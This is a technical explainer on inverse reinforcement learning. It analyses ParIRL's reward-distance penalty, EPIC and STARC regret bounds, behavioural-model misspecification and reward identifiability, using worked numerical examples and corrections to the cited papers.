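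The compromise is 12.9° from R₁, which is equivalent to scaling both canonical rewards to the same size and then blending them with 81% of the weight on R₁ and 19% on R₂. In the earlier example with destinations A, B and C, suppose R₁ is (2, 1, 0) and R₂ is (1, 0, 1), which are uncorrelated when the three states count equally. The blend is then equivalent to about (2, 0.6, 0). B is worth less than under R₁ because the second expert dislikes it, but the order is still A, B, C. C would overtake B only if the blend were more than 30° from R₁.

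The small constant also limits the number of steps. If the penalty alone determined the result and the small target stayed at 0.100, the angle between the two reward functions would shrink from 90° to 64°, 40° and then 16°. In the fifth step the reward functions would pass each other, and the policies would no longer be in order of preference. A run of eleven steps from the same starting angle would need a constant below about 0.04.

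### Three or more experts

With more than two experts, ParIRL adds a squared term to the penalty for each extra reference reward. The minimum sum of the distances again comes from the triangle inequality. For three reference rewards, there is one inequality for each pair. Adding the three inequalities counts each distance from R twice, so

d(R, R₁) + d(R, R₂) + d(R, R₃) ≥ ½ × [d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃) + d(R₁, R₃)]

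Kim and colleagues derive this inequality correctly and intend to use its right-hand side as the sum of the targets. Their general formula for M experts, equation 31 in the paper, does not match it. As printed, the formula is

sum of targets = 1/(M − 1) × (sum of d(R_k, R_l) over all k and all l from 1 to M)

This counts each pair twice, once as (k, l) and once as (l, k). For three experts, the result is double the right-hand side of the inequality. For two experts, it is 2 × d(R₁, R₂), which is double the sum in the main text.

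The discrepancy affects anyone reimplementing the method, because the paper's pseudocode refers to the general formula even for two experts. In the worked example, the formula as printed would give a sum of 1.414 and targets of 0.100 and 1.314, but an EPIC distance cannot exceed 1. The double counting is probably a misprint, and summing over each pair once fixes it.

Even the corrected sum is harder to reach with three experts than with two. If the three reference rewards are all uncorrelated, the corrected sum is 1.06, but the lowest total any reward function can achieve is about 1.38, with an equal blend of the three. This gap is much larger than with two experts, so the penalty would have more influence on the new reward function.

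### How this differs from regularising the policy

Kim and colleagues call their procedure "reward distance regularized IRL", which is easy to confuse with an older method called regularized IRL. Regularising means adding a term to an objective to favour some solutions over others, and the two methods regularise different things.

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regularise the policy. In their setting, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

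r(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s))

where Ω is a strongly convex function of the policy's action probabilities in the current state. Strong convexity guarantees that each reward function has exactly one optimal policy. A constant reward function then no longer explains every demonstration, because it makes only one policy optimal, namely the one that minimises Ω.

If Ω is the negative of the entropy, this becomes maximum entropy IRL. Jeon and colleagues generalise AIRL to other choices of Ω, such as one based on Tsallis entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy under which the optimal policy can give some actions a probability of exactly zero. Their method doesn't measure the distance between reward functions. It also doesn't determine which reward function is correct, because, as they prove, adding potential shaping leaves the regularised optimal policy unchanged. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered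 via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "regularized" in the same sense, with a strongly convex regulariser on the policy.

ParIRL keeps AIRL's entropy bonus in its policy update and adds a distance penalty, weighted by β, which changes the reward function that the policy then optimises. Increasing β would bring the reward function's distances closer to their targets. A larger weight on the entropy bonus would instead make the agent act more randomly under the same reward function.

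There are also penalties on the reward function that have nothing to do with distances between reward functions. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, use

(average of (R − λ_E)² over expert steps) + (average of (R − λ_π)² over policy steps)

where λ_E and λ_π are two numbers that the algorithm adjusts during training. The formula looks like ParIRL's penalty, since both square the difference from a target. But the targets here are values for the reward itself, and their purpose is to keep rewards bounded and learning stable. Doubling every reward would generally change this penalty if the targets stayed fixed, while every EPIC distance would remain the same.

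## What the regret bounds prove

Kim and colleagues justify small target distances with a regret theorem from the original EPIC paper, and build their own theorem on it. Both theorems give an upper bound on regret that shrinks as the distance shrinks. However, the bound is usually far above any regret that could occur, and Kim and colleagues' version holds only if the reference rewards are already correct.

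### The bound for finite environments

Let T be the true reward function and R a learned one. Write π_T and π_R for policies that are optimal under each, and G_T(π) for the expected return of a policy π measured by T. The regret from optimising R is then G_T(π_T) − G_T(π_R). In their Theorem 4.9, Gleave and colleagues prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions

G_T(π_T) − G_T(π_R) ≤ 16 × K × ‖T‖ × d(T, R) / (1 − γ)

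The symbols on the right-hand side have the following meanings:

- d(T, R) is the EPIC distance between the two reward functions.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.
- ‖T‖ is the typical size of the true rewards. The theorem doesn't define it, but the proof in the appendix uses the root mean square. To calculate it, draw a state, an action and a next state independently, average the squared reward over all such draws, and take the square root.
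- K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's coverage probability.

The bound depends on the environment's dynamics only through K, so it also applies to untested environments, which is its main advantage over watching a trained policy. A uniform coverage distribution always gives a finite K, no larger than the number of possible transitions, which is |S|² × |A| for |S| states and |A| actions. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no value of K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

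### Why the bound holds

The example with destinations A, B and C shows where each factor comes from. The true values are (2, 1, 0), the learned values are (2, 0, 1), and γ is 0.9. With three states, two actions and uniform coverage, K is 18, because an agent that stays in one state can repeat a single transition forever, and that transition has a coverage probability of 1/18. The EPIC distance is 0.5. If A is out of reach, the agent goes to C instead of B, and its regret is 10.

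The proof has five steps:

1. Standardise both reward functions by canonicalising them and dividing each by its root mean square. This gives (1.22, 0, −1.22) and (1.22, −1.22, 0) and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The root-mean-square difference between the two is 1, which is twice the EPIC distance.
2. Replace the root-mean-square difference with the average absolute difference, which is never larger. Here it is 0.82.
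3. Bound the difference in returns. At each time step, the expected difference in reward under either policy is at most K times the average difference under the coverage distribution. Adding up the discounted steps shows that the two functions' returns for the same policy differ by at most 18 × 1 × 10 = 180.
4. Compare the policies. Measured by R, π_R does at least as well as π_T. Changing the measure from R to T can lower the return of π_R by at most 180 and raise that of π_T by at most 180, so the regret is at most 360.
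5. Return to the original scale by multiplying by the root mean square of T's canonical version. The theorem uses 4‖T‖ as an upper limit for this number. Here ‖T‖ is 1.29, so the final bound is 360 × 5.16, or about 1,859.

Swapping T and R in the argument bounds the regret measured by R. The same argument shows that if K is fixed, regret goes to zero as the distance does.

### How large the bound is

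With three states, two actions, uniform coverage and γ at 0.9, the bound is 2,880 times ‖T‖ times the distance. Rewards in the example range from 0 to 2 per step, so no two policies can differ in return by more than 20. The bound there is 1,859, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible differences. For the bound to fall below 20, the distance would have to be under 0.0054, which requires a correlation above 0.99994.

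Some of this excess comes from the proof's convenient approximations. The table shows what happens when more exact values replace them.

| Quantity in the A, B, C example | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound as the theorem states it | 1,859 |
| Bound with the actual size of T's canonical rewards in place of 4‖T‖ | 294 |
| The same, with K = 3 because rewards depend only on the state entered | 49 |
| Largest regret possible in any environment | 20 |
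| Actual regret when A is out of reach | 10 |
| Actual regret when A is within reach | 0 |

Even the improved bound is more than twice the largest possible regret, and it gets looser quickly as the environment grows. With 100 states and four actions, K can be 40,000, which makes the bound 6.4 million times ‖T‖ times the distance.

A better proof could not remove all the dependence on K, because a small distance can allow large regret in a big environment. Suppose half of 1,000 states are worth 1 per step and the other half are worth 0. A learned reward function has all these values right except that it gives one of the states worth 0 a value of 2. Under uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is only 0.063. But an agent that can reach any state goes to the overvalued one and stays there, earning 0 when it could have earned 10, which is the highest regret any policy could have.

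A narrower coverage distribution does not avoid the problem. In the A, B, C example, putting 90% of the weight on entering A and 5% on each of the others reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.33. But an agent that settles in B or C now spends all its time where the coverage probability is 0.05 so, when only the state entered matters, K rises from 3 to 20. The product of K and the distance, which determines the bound, rises from 1.5 to 6.6. With no weight on B, the distance is zero, but no valid K exists.

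K is at least 1. It equals 1 only if, at every time step, each transition is exactly as likely under both policies as under the coverage distribution. The two policies then earn the same return, so the regret is zero.

The proof by Gleave and colleagues covers fewer cases than the theorem states, because it uses results that assume the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently. Uniform coverage satisfies this assumption, but the trajectory transitions that ParIRL uses do not, since the next state depends on the state and action. The argument still works if the largest absolute true reward replaces ‖T‖, which makes the bound larger.

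The theorem also compares optimal policies, whereas AIRL and ParIRL train with an entropy bonus. With two actions, the bonus is at most log 2 (0.69) per step. At γ = 0.9, even a perfectly trained policy can therefore fall short of the best return under the learned reward by up to 6.9. This shortfall is in addition to the regret that the theorem covers.

### The continuous version

The finite argument does not hold for robots and cars, because their states and actions are continuous. An optimal policy may follow a thin path to which the coverage distribution assigns zero probability. Changing the rewards on that path would change the regret without changing the EPIC distance.

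Gleave and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that rewards change gradually. If two transitions are one unit apart, their rewards may differ by at most L, which is known as a Lipschitz condition. Their Theorem A.16 then gives

regret ≤ 16 × ‖T‖ × [α × d(T, R) / (1 − γ) + L × (sum over t of γ^t × B(t))]

B(t) measures how far the two optimal policies are from the coverage distribution at step t. It uses a relaxed version of the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The relaxed version lets each point receive up to α times its coverage probability, for any α ≥ 1. B(t) is the larger of the two policies' relaxed distances. If α is as large as K in the finite theorem, no probability has to move, so B(t) is zero and the bound reduces to the finite one.

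The printed theorem mistakenly defines L for the original reward functions, but the proof requires the value for the standardised ones. As a result, dividing all the rewards by 100 divides the last term of the printed bound by 10,000, even though it divides the regret by only 100. Using the standardised value of L corrects the mistake.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each transition, coverage is uniform, and each policy settles at a point well away from the ends. Spreading one policy's probability until it is at most α times the coverage probability requires an average movement of 1/(4α). The expression in brackets becomes

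[α × d + L/(4α)] / (1 − γ)

A larger α increases the distance term and reduces the coverage term. The best α gives a bound of √(L × d) / (1 − γ), so cutting the distance to a quarter only halves the bound.

With L = 4, d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the best α is 10 and the bound is 32‖T‖. If the true reward rises evenly from −1 to 1 along the line, ‖T‖ is 0.58 and the bound is 18.5. The largest possible regret is 20, so even in this simple case a distance of 0.01 rules out only regrets above 18.5.

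Gleave and colleagues also prove that regret in continuous environments goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, provided the coverage density stays above some fixed minimum everywhere. This result doesn't show how small the distance must be for regret to be acceptable.

### ParIRL's theorem and its hidden assumption

Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns a user whose true reward function is T = ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂. With R₁ and R₂ again as the reference rewards and R as the new reward function, the theorem for two objectives is

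G_T(π_T) − G_T(π_R) ≤ 32 × ‖T‖ × [α/(1 − γ) × (ω₁d(R, R₁) + ω₂d(R, R₂)) + L × Δ]

Here Δ is the sum of the discounted relaxed Wasserstein distances between the new policy's transitions and the coverage distribution. The true objectives appear on the left, but the distances on the right involve only inferred reward functions, so the proof has to connect the two.

It does so in its opening equation. Because T is a weighted sum, regret splits into one part for each objective:

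G_T(π_T) − G_T(π_R) = ω₁[G_r₁(π_T) − G_r₁(π_R)] + ω₂[G_r₂(π_T) − G_r₂(π_R)]

This is correct, but Kim and colleagues write the inferred rewards R₁ and R₂ where the true rewards r₁ and r₂ belong. They justify this by the linearity of T, but linearity does not relate a true reward function to an inferred one. The equation holds if each reference reward equals the corresponding true objective, apart from shaping. The two must therefore have the same scale, which cannot be determined from demonstrations of optimal behaviour.

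Without this assumption, the theorem is false. Suppose the true values are (2, 1, 0) for both objectives, and both reference rewards swap B and C. A new reward function that copies them is at distance 0 from both. With uniform coverage and α at 18, Δ is also zero, so the theorem implies zero regret. If A cannot be reached, the actual regret is 10.

Perfect inference would not always satisfy the assumption either. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, each expert is optimal for a weighted mixture of the objectives. Suppose the experts weight speed and energy saving at 80:20 and 20:80, and R₁ and R₂ recover these mixtures exactly. A user who wants 70:30 would get 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂, which weights the objectives at 62:38. The correct mixture is 83% R₁ and 17% R₂, but calculating it requires the experts' weights, which ParIRL doesn't have.

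The proof then replaces π_T in each part with the policy that is optimal for that part's reference reward. This is valid because no policy can earn more under that reward, but π_T has to balance both rewards, while each replacement only has to maximise one. For example, suppose the reference rewards for A, B and C are (2, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5, 2), and the user weights them equally. The best policy for the user goes to B and earns 15 under each reference reward, while the two replacement policies go to A and C and each earn 20 under their own reward. Going to B has zero regret, but this step already allows for a regret of 5.

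As a result, the bound favours the wrong reward functions. It contains the weighted sum of distances that Kim and colleagues rejected as a penalty, and that sum is lowest when the new reward function copies one of the references. The penalty they chose instead can increase the bound, because it pushes the new reward function away from a reference that is closer than its target distance. Minimising the training loss therefore doesn't always lower the bound, although Kim and colleagues write that the loss allows the bound to be "directly optimized".

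Next, the proof applies the continuous theorem to each reference reward. Kim and colleagues argue that, because the coverage data come from the reference policies, the Wasserstein terms for those policies vanish once α is at least the number of policies. Their supporting lemma is correct. For example, if coverage is the average of two distributions, each one's probability is at most twice the coverage probability everywhere, so α = 2 is enough.

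However, the theorem requires this at each time step, while the dataset combines all the steps. With two policies and episodes of 1,000 steps, a transition that one policy makes only at the start of each episode makes up one in 2,000 of the combined transitions. Guaranteeing that the terms vanish could therefore require an α of 2,000, which would make the distance part of the bound 1,000 times larger.

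The lemma also covers only the environment where the data were collected. After transfer, even the reference policies may make transitions that are absent from the data. The remaining term, Δ, depends on which states the new policy visits, and the distance penalty does not control it directly.

Finally, the proof replaces the sizes of the inferred rewards with twice the size of T, on the grounds that inferred rewards are bounded in practice. Boundedness does not justify this step, because the two objectives could nearly cancel even if the inferred rewards were exactly right. For example, with equal weights and objectives of (1, 0, −1) and (−0.8, 0, 0.8), T is (0.1, 0, −0.1). The larger objective is then ten times the size of T, which exceeds the factor of two used in the proof.

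### What closeness to a reference reward can guarantee

Adding the reference reward's own error repairs the main gap. By the triangle inequality, the distance from R to the truth satisfies

|d(R, R₁) − d(R₁, T)| ≤ d(R, T) ≤ d(R, R₁) + d(R₁, T)

as long as all three distances use the same coverage distribution and the same distributions for canonicalising. Putting the upper limit into Theorem 4.9 gives

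regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖T‖ × [d(R, R₁) + d(R₁, T)] / (1 − γ)

The penalty can reduce only d(R, R₁). The other distance is the error in the reference, which was fixed before the penalty took effect.

This error can be large. In one of Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments, a reward function inferred by AIRL was about 0.57 from the true one. If that function is the reference and the penalty keeps a new reward function within 0.1 of it, the new function is between 0.47 and 0.67 from the truth. Working with angles narrows the range slightly, to between 0.49 and 0.65. The upper end is much too large for a useful regret bound. The penalty can also do harm, because any reward function within 0.1 of the truth is at least 0.47 from this reference, and the penalty would discourage choosing it.

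Staying close to a good reference limits the error. If the reference is within 0.05 of the truth and the new function stays within 0.1 of the reference, the new function is within 0.15 of the truth. The penalty could then prevent a much larger error from a small or misleading set of demonstrations. However, ParIRL's penalty pushes the distance towards a target value instead of only capping it. If the reference were exactly right and the target were 0.1, meeting the target would put the new function exactly 0.1 from the truth.

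As a related use for the bound, Gleave and colleagues propose grouping learned reward functions by distance, examining one member of a group with interpretability tools, and extending some of the resulting assurance to the others. They also expect larger groups to be more likely to be correct, because several methods have reached a similar answer. A penalty could keep a new reward function close to one already examined this way. ParIRL's reference rewards have had no such check, and their agreement with the new function is weak evidence of correctness, because the penalty produces it.

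### Why a large distance need not mean regret

EPIC provides no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance computed from the reward functions alone could provide one for every environment. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same expected return. Regret is then zero, however much the reward functions differ.

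Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC distances, which take the environment's dynamics into account. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use one of these distances to study errors in inferred rewards and argue against using EPIC for that purpose. Their distance is based on the fact that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes how reward is spread over the possible next states without changing the expected reward for any state and action.

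The standard form of a reward function is the function with the smallest sum of squared rewards among all those that differ from it by shaping and S′-redistribution, scaled to unit length unless it is zero everywhere. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their standard forms. It is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way in that environment. In the random environment above, every reward function that depends only on the states has a standard form of zero, so the distances between such functions are correctly zero.

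A coin-toss example shows how STARC differs from EPIC. At each step, an agent chooses to play or rest, then a fair coin determines whether the next state is heads or tails. The table gives three reward functions and their distances from the steady one, using uniform coverage for EPIC.

| Reward function | Play, heads | Play, tails | Rest | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
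| Steady | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| High stakes | 100 | −98 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

Playing is worth 1 on average under all three functions, so any given policy has the same expected return under all of them. STARC reduces all three to the same smallest version, worth 0.5 for playing and −0.5 for resting. Under EPIC, the steady and high-stakes functions are almost as far apart as two unrelated functions. A distance penalty based on EPIC would therefore push a learned reward function away from alternatives that make no difference to behaviour in this environment.

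The same sensitivity becomes useful when the environment changes. If the coin now lands on heads only 40% of the time and the high-stakes function is the true one, playing is worth 40 − 58.8 = −18.8 per step, so resting is best. An agent trained on the steady function keeps playing, and with γ at 0.9 its regret is 188. The STARC distance computed for the fair coin is zero, so it doesn't reveal this regret. The distance computed for the new coin would be above zero, but computing it requires knowing the new probabilities.

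A positive STARC distance doesn't guarantee regret for an optimal policy either. Skalse and Abate note that two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still rank other policies differently, as the two functions in the A, B, C example do when A is reachable.

According to Kim and colleagues, any reward distance with a regret guarantee could replace EPIC in ParIRL. Using STARC would require the transition probabilities and make the penalty specific to one environment, which is a disadvantage if the aim is safe transfer. The theorem's hidden assumption would also remain, because the penalty would still measure distances from inferred reward functions.

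## Errors that all the inferred rewards share

ParIRL's penalty depends only on the differences between inferred reward functions, so it can be small even when they are all wrong in the same way. This can happen when an algorithm applies the same wrong behavioural model to every demonstrator, or when all the demonstrators act in one environment, which leaves part of the reward undetermined.

### Which wrong behavioural models do no harm

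Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong behavioural models still lead to a correct reward function. Let f be the model that the algorithm assumes and g the rule that the demonstrator really follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data and a true reward function T, the algorithm observes the policy g(T) and returns some R for which f(R) = g(T). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if

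- every such R is equivalent to T, whatever T is;
- f would also lead to an equivalent reward function if it were the correct model;
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the algorithm never observes behaviour that its model rules out;
- f and g are different.

Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for three common models. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The temperature parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions.

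| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if the optimal policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

The optimality model fails the stricter test even when it is correct, because reward functions with the same optimal policies can rank suboptimal policies differently.

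AIRL and ParIRL assume maximum causal entropy, so they would infer the wrong rewards from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Suppose one door leads to a room worth 1 and another to a hall with three exits worth 0.5 each. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses the room 62% of the time. The maximum causal entropy model adds a bonus of log 3, about 1.1, to the hall for its choice of exits. To match the 62%, an algorithm using this model would infer that each exit is worth 1.6 less than the room, when the true difference is 0.5.

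An algorithm must also assume a discount factor and a set of dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that if either differs at all from what the demonstrator used, almost no natural behavioural model guarantees the right optimal policies. But this test requires an exact match, and they write that small errors would "presumably" lead to similar policies.

### Small mistakes with large effects

In their 2024 paper on the sensitivity of IRL, Skalse and Abate show that small errors do not always have small effects. Instead of requiring the learned and true reward functions to be equivalent, they measure the STARC distance between them, and call a model ε-robust if this distance is always at most ε. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are ε-robust only if the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one.

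A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, however small the error, fails this test for every ε below 0.5 in any environment where actions matter. As with EPIC, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, which is a large error, though Skalse and Abate overstate it by describing it as nearly orthogonal.

Skalse and Abate explain the result for discount factors with a three-state example. An agent can go from s₀ straight to s₂ or make a detour through s₁. If the reward for the first step of the detour rises by 0.9x and the reward for the second falls by x, the changes cancel when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and behaviour stays the same. When γ is 0.89, the same changes raise the value of the detour by 0.01x, which is 10 when x is 1,000. An algorithm that assumes the wrong γ therefore cannot rule out reward functions that lead to very different behaviour under the correct γ. They note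 that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The paper's example for dynamics uses a grid where the action "right" moves the agent straight right or along either right-hand diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for every move to the right and −1 for every move to the left. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give "right" an average reward of 1, so a demonstrator on this grid behaves identically under either. On a grid where every move goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

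Even with the correct γ and dynamics, a small change in the observed policy can reverse how the inferred reward ranks policies. In the example with destinations A, B and C, the reward functions (0.002, 0.001, 0) and (−0.002, −0.001, 0) rank all policies in opposite orders. But under maximum causal entropy with γ at 0.9, both lead the demonstrator to choose each destination about a third of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every continuous behavioural model, one in which a small change in reward causes only a small change in policy. Excluding tiny rewards does not prevent this, because adding the same large shaping term to both functions makes them large without changing either policy.

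### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between its parameters θ and the true ones. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to the model's.

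Hong and colleagues also prove a worst-case result. When actions are continuous, any dataset and any assumed model are compatible with a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The dataset contains a single choice of 1, so the algorithm infers that θ is close to 1. The true θ is close to 0, but the demonstrator overvalues an interval around 1 so narrow that the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model is negligible. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the bias must fall exactly on the recorded actions.

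Their positive result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2 / c) × KL divergence

where the constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as θ changes. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, so θ is typically off by no more than 0.2.

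With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. At the true θ, the assumed model's loss on the demonstrations exceeds the lowest loss possible for any model by exactly the KL divergence.
2. The algorithm chooses the θ with the lowest loss under the assumed model. Since even this loss cannot be below the limit for all models, moving from the true θ to the inferred one reduces the loss by at most the KL divergence.
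3. Strong log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its minimum. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is proportional to the error in γ, but it is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 7.3, whereas a model that chose among the four actions at random would have a divergence of at most log 4, about 1.4. Improving the human model lowers the upper bound on the reward error but may not reduce the error itself.

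In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward error fell as the human model improved. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators on three grids, and demonstrators with false beliefs or incomplete training in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. But each experiment had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of the pad, which left little room for ambiguity.

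### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure error. In the three-state example, suppose the direct route is worth 0, and the detour gives a reward of 8.95 on the first step and −10 on the second. A demonstrator with γ = 0.89 values the detour at 8.95 − 8.9 = 0.05 and takes it slightly more than half the time. An algorithm that is given the −10 but assumes γ = 0.9 infers a first reward of 9.05, which gives the detour the same value, 9.05 − 9 = 0.05.

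This error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, since the parameter is off by only about 1%, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, since the true and inferred reward functions rank the routes in opposite orders. When γ is 0.9, the detour is worth −0.05 under the true reward function and 0.05 under the inferred one. An agent that takes the detour loses 0.05, which is the most it can lose in this environment but very little compared with a reward of 10.

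The papers' assumptions also differ. If the algorithm has to infer both rewards, 900.05 and −1,000 fit the demonstrator's behaviour just as well. An agent that could stop halfway would then expect to collect 900, but the true reward is 8.95. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the demonstrations determine the parameters uniquely and that rewards are bounded. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function by default, and a single bad pair is enough to fail their test. They acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of the failures, provided the set still includes the true one.

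The positive guarantee does not cover AIRL or ParIRL with a neural network as the reward function, because the data cannot determine the network's parameters uniquely. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. The negative theorems cover flexible reward functions, but they show only that serious failures are possible, not how often a real algorithm would produce them.

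### What a single environment leaves undetermined

Even a perfect behavioural model leaves some of the reward undetermined. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes exactly which reward functions we cannot distinguish by observing a policy. It covers rewards that depend on the state and action, and demonstrators who may also have to keep some quantity, such as time spent speeding, below a limit.

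With an entropy bonus and no active limit, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping. The paper's test environment is a grid with 36 cells and four actions, so a reward function consists of 144 numbers. Shaping leaves 36 degrees of freedom, one for each state's potential.

The reward is more ambiguous in two other cases. Under regularisers other than entropy, the demonstrator may never take some action, and lowering the reward for that action then does not change the behaviour. If the demonstrator reaches a safety limit, many larger rewards for the limited action fit the behaviour equally well. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, two actions are worth 0 and 2, and a rule caps the second at 75% of choices. Without the rule, the demonstrator would choose it 88% of the time. An algorithm that does not account for the rule infers a difference of log 3,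 or about 1.1, instead of 2. It would make the same error with every demonstrator who had the same preferences and obeyed the same rule.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not resolve the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sample size that guarantees a policy close to the demonstrator's. With 36 reward features of size at most 1, feature weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and γ at 0.9, about 23,300 demonstrations of 42 steps are enough. The resulting policy's return, including any entropy bonus, is then within 0.1 per step of the demonstrator's, with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

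Transfer requires much more, because shaping state-action rewards can do harm once the dynamics change, as in the earlier case of the blocked left turn. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for transfer to all nearby dynamics and all safety limits, every recovered reward function leads to the correct behaviour only if each equals the true one up to a constant. If any reward function is allowed and there is more than one state, IRL from a single environment never meets this condition.

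Restricting the reward function to a weighted sum of known features can solve the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a matrix test for whether any combination of the features could be mistaken for shaping or a safety cost. The test applies only if the true reward function is such a weighted sum. Features that can represent a constant reward fail the test, because a constant is a form of shaping. To rule out constants, one would first have to fix the reward of some state at 0.

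*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that learning from two experts whose environments have sufficiently different dynamics guarantees transfer to any dynamics, while learning from a single expert guarantees transfer only to small changes in dynamics. This is consistent with the earlier result because the guarantee allows a small loss of return instead of requiring identical behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also judges transfer by loss of return, using the largest loss across a set of possible dynamics.

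The second expert helps because its environment is different, not simply because it adds data. ParIRL's experts act in the same environment, so both sets of demonstrations leave the same shaping undetermined. An algorithm that chooses the shaping in the same way each time would produce reward functions that agree without being correct.

### Two experts with the same outdated map

The earlier A, B, C example shows how the penalty can miss a shared error. The numbers here do not come from any of the papers. Two experts each choose a road once per trip and stay wherever it leads. Both use an outdated map that swaps the roads to B and C. The algorithm correctly assumes maximum causal entropy but wrongly assumes that the experts know where the roads lead. Both experts and the algorithm use γ = 0.9, there are unlimited trips, and the algorithm sets the lowest value to 0.

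| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True values of A, B and C | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0.12, 0) |
| Trips ending at A, B and C | 67%, 9%, 24% | 63%, 9%, 28% |
| Inferred values | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0, 0.12) |
| EPIC distance from inferred to true values | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The two inferred reward functions are only 0.06 apart. The two true ones are exactly as far apart, because the map swaps the same two destinations for both experts. No penalty based on the distances between inferred reward functions could therefore detect the swap.

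Suppose a user's true values are halfway between the experts', at (0.2, 0.11, 0). A ParIRL-style penalty with the new reward function's targets set halfway between the two references is almost zero for (0.2, 0, 0.11), which still has B and C the wrong way round, but 0.54 for the user's true values. With ParIRL's weight of 9, the penalty on the true values adds 4.9 to the loss, several times the 1.39 that the AIRL terms contribute when D is 1/2 everywhere. The penalty therefore strongly favours the wrong reward function. If A becomes unreachable, an agent trained on that reward function goes to C, which is worth 0 to the user.

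This example shows only that agreement between experts provides no protection when both have been misled in the same way. It does not show that a small modelling error can cause a large reward error, because the map swaps two destinations completely.

### When disagreement is informative

If only the first expert had the outdated map, the two inferred reward functions would be 0.55 apart. By the triangle inequality, the errors in the two inferred functions add up to at least the distance between them minus the distance between the experts' true reward functions. Here this minimum is 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49, close to the actual total of 0.50. But the distance between the inferred functions does not identify which expert was misread.

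Usually nobody knows how far apart the true reward functions are. ParIRL deliberately uses experts with different priorities, so a large distance between their inferred rewards may reflect real differences in what the experts want. Disagreement is stronger evidence of error when the true reward function should be the same, as when one person provides both sets of demonstrations. The rewards also have to be inferred separately, with no penalty on the distance between them.

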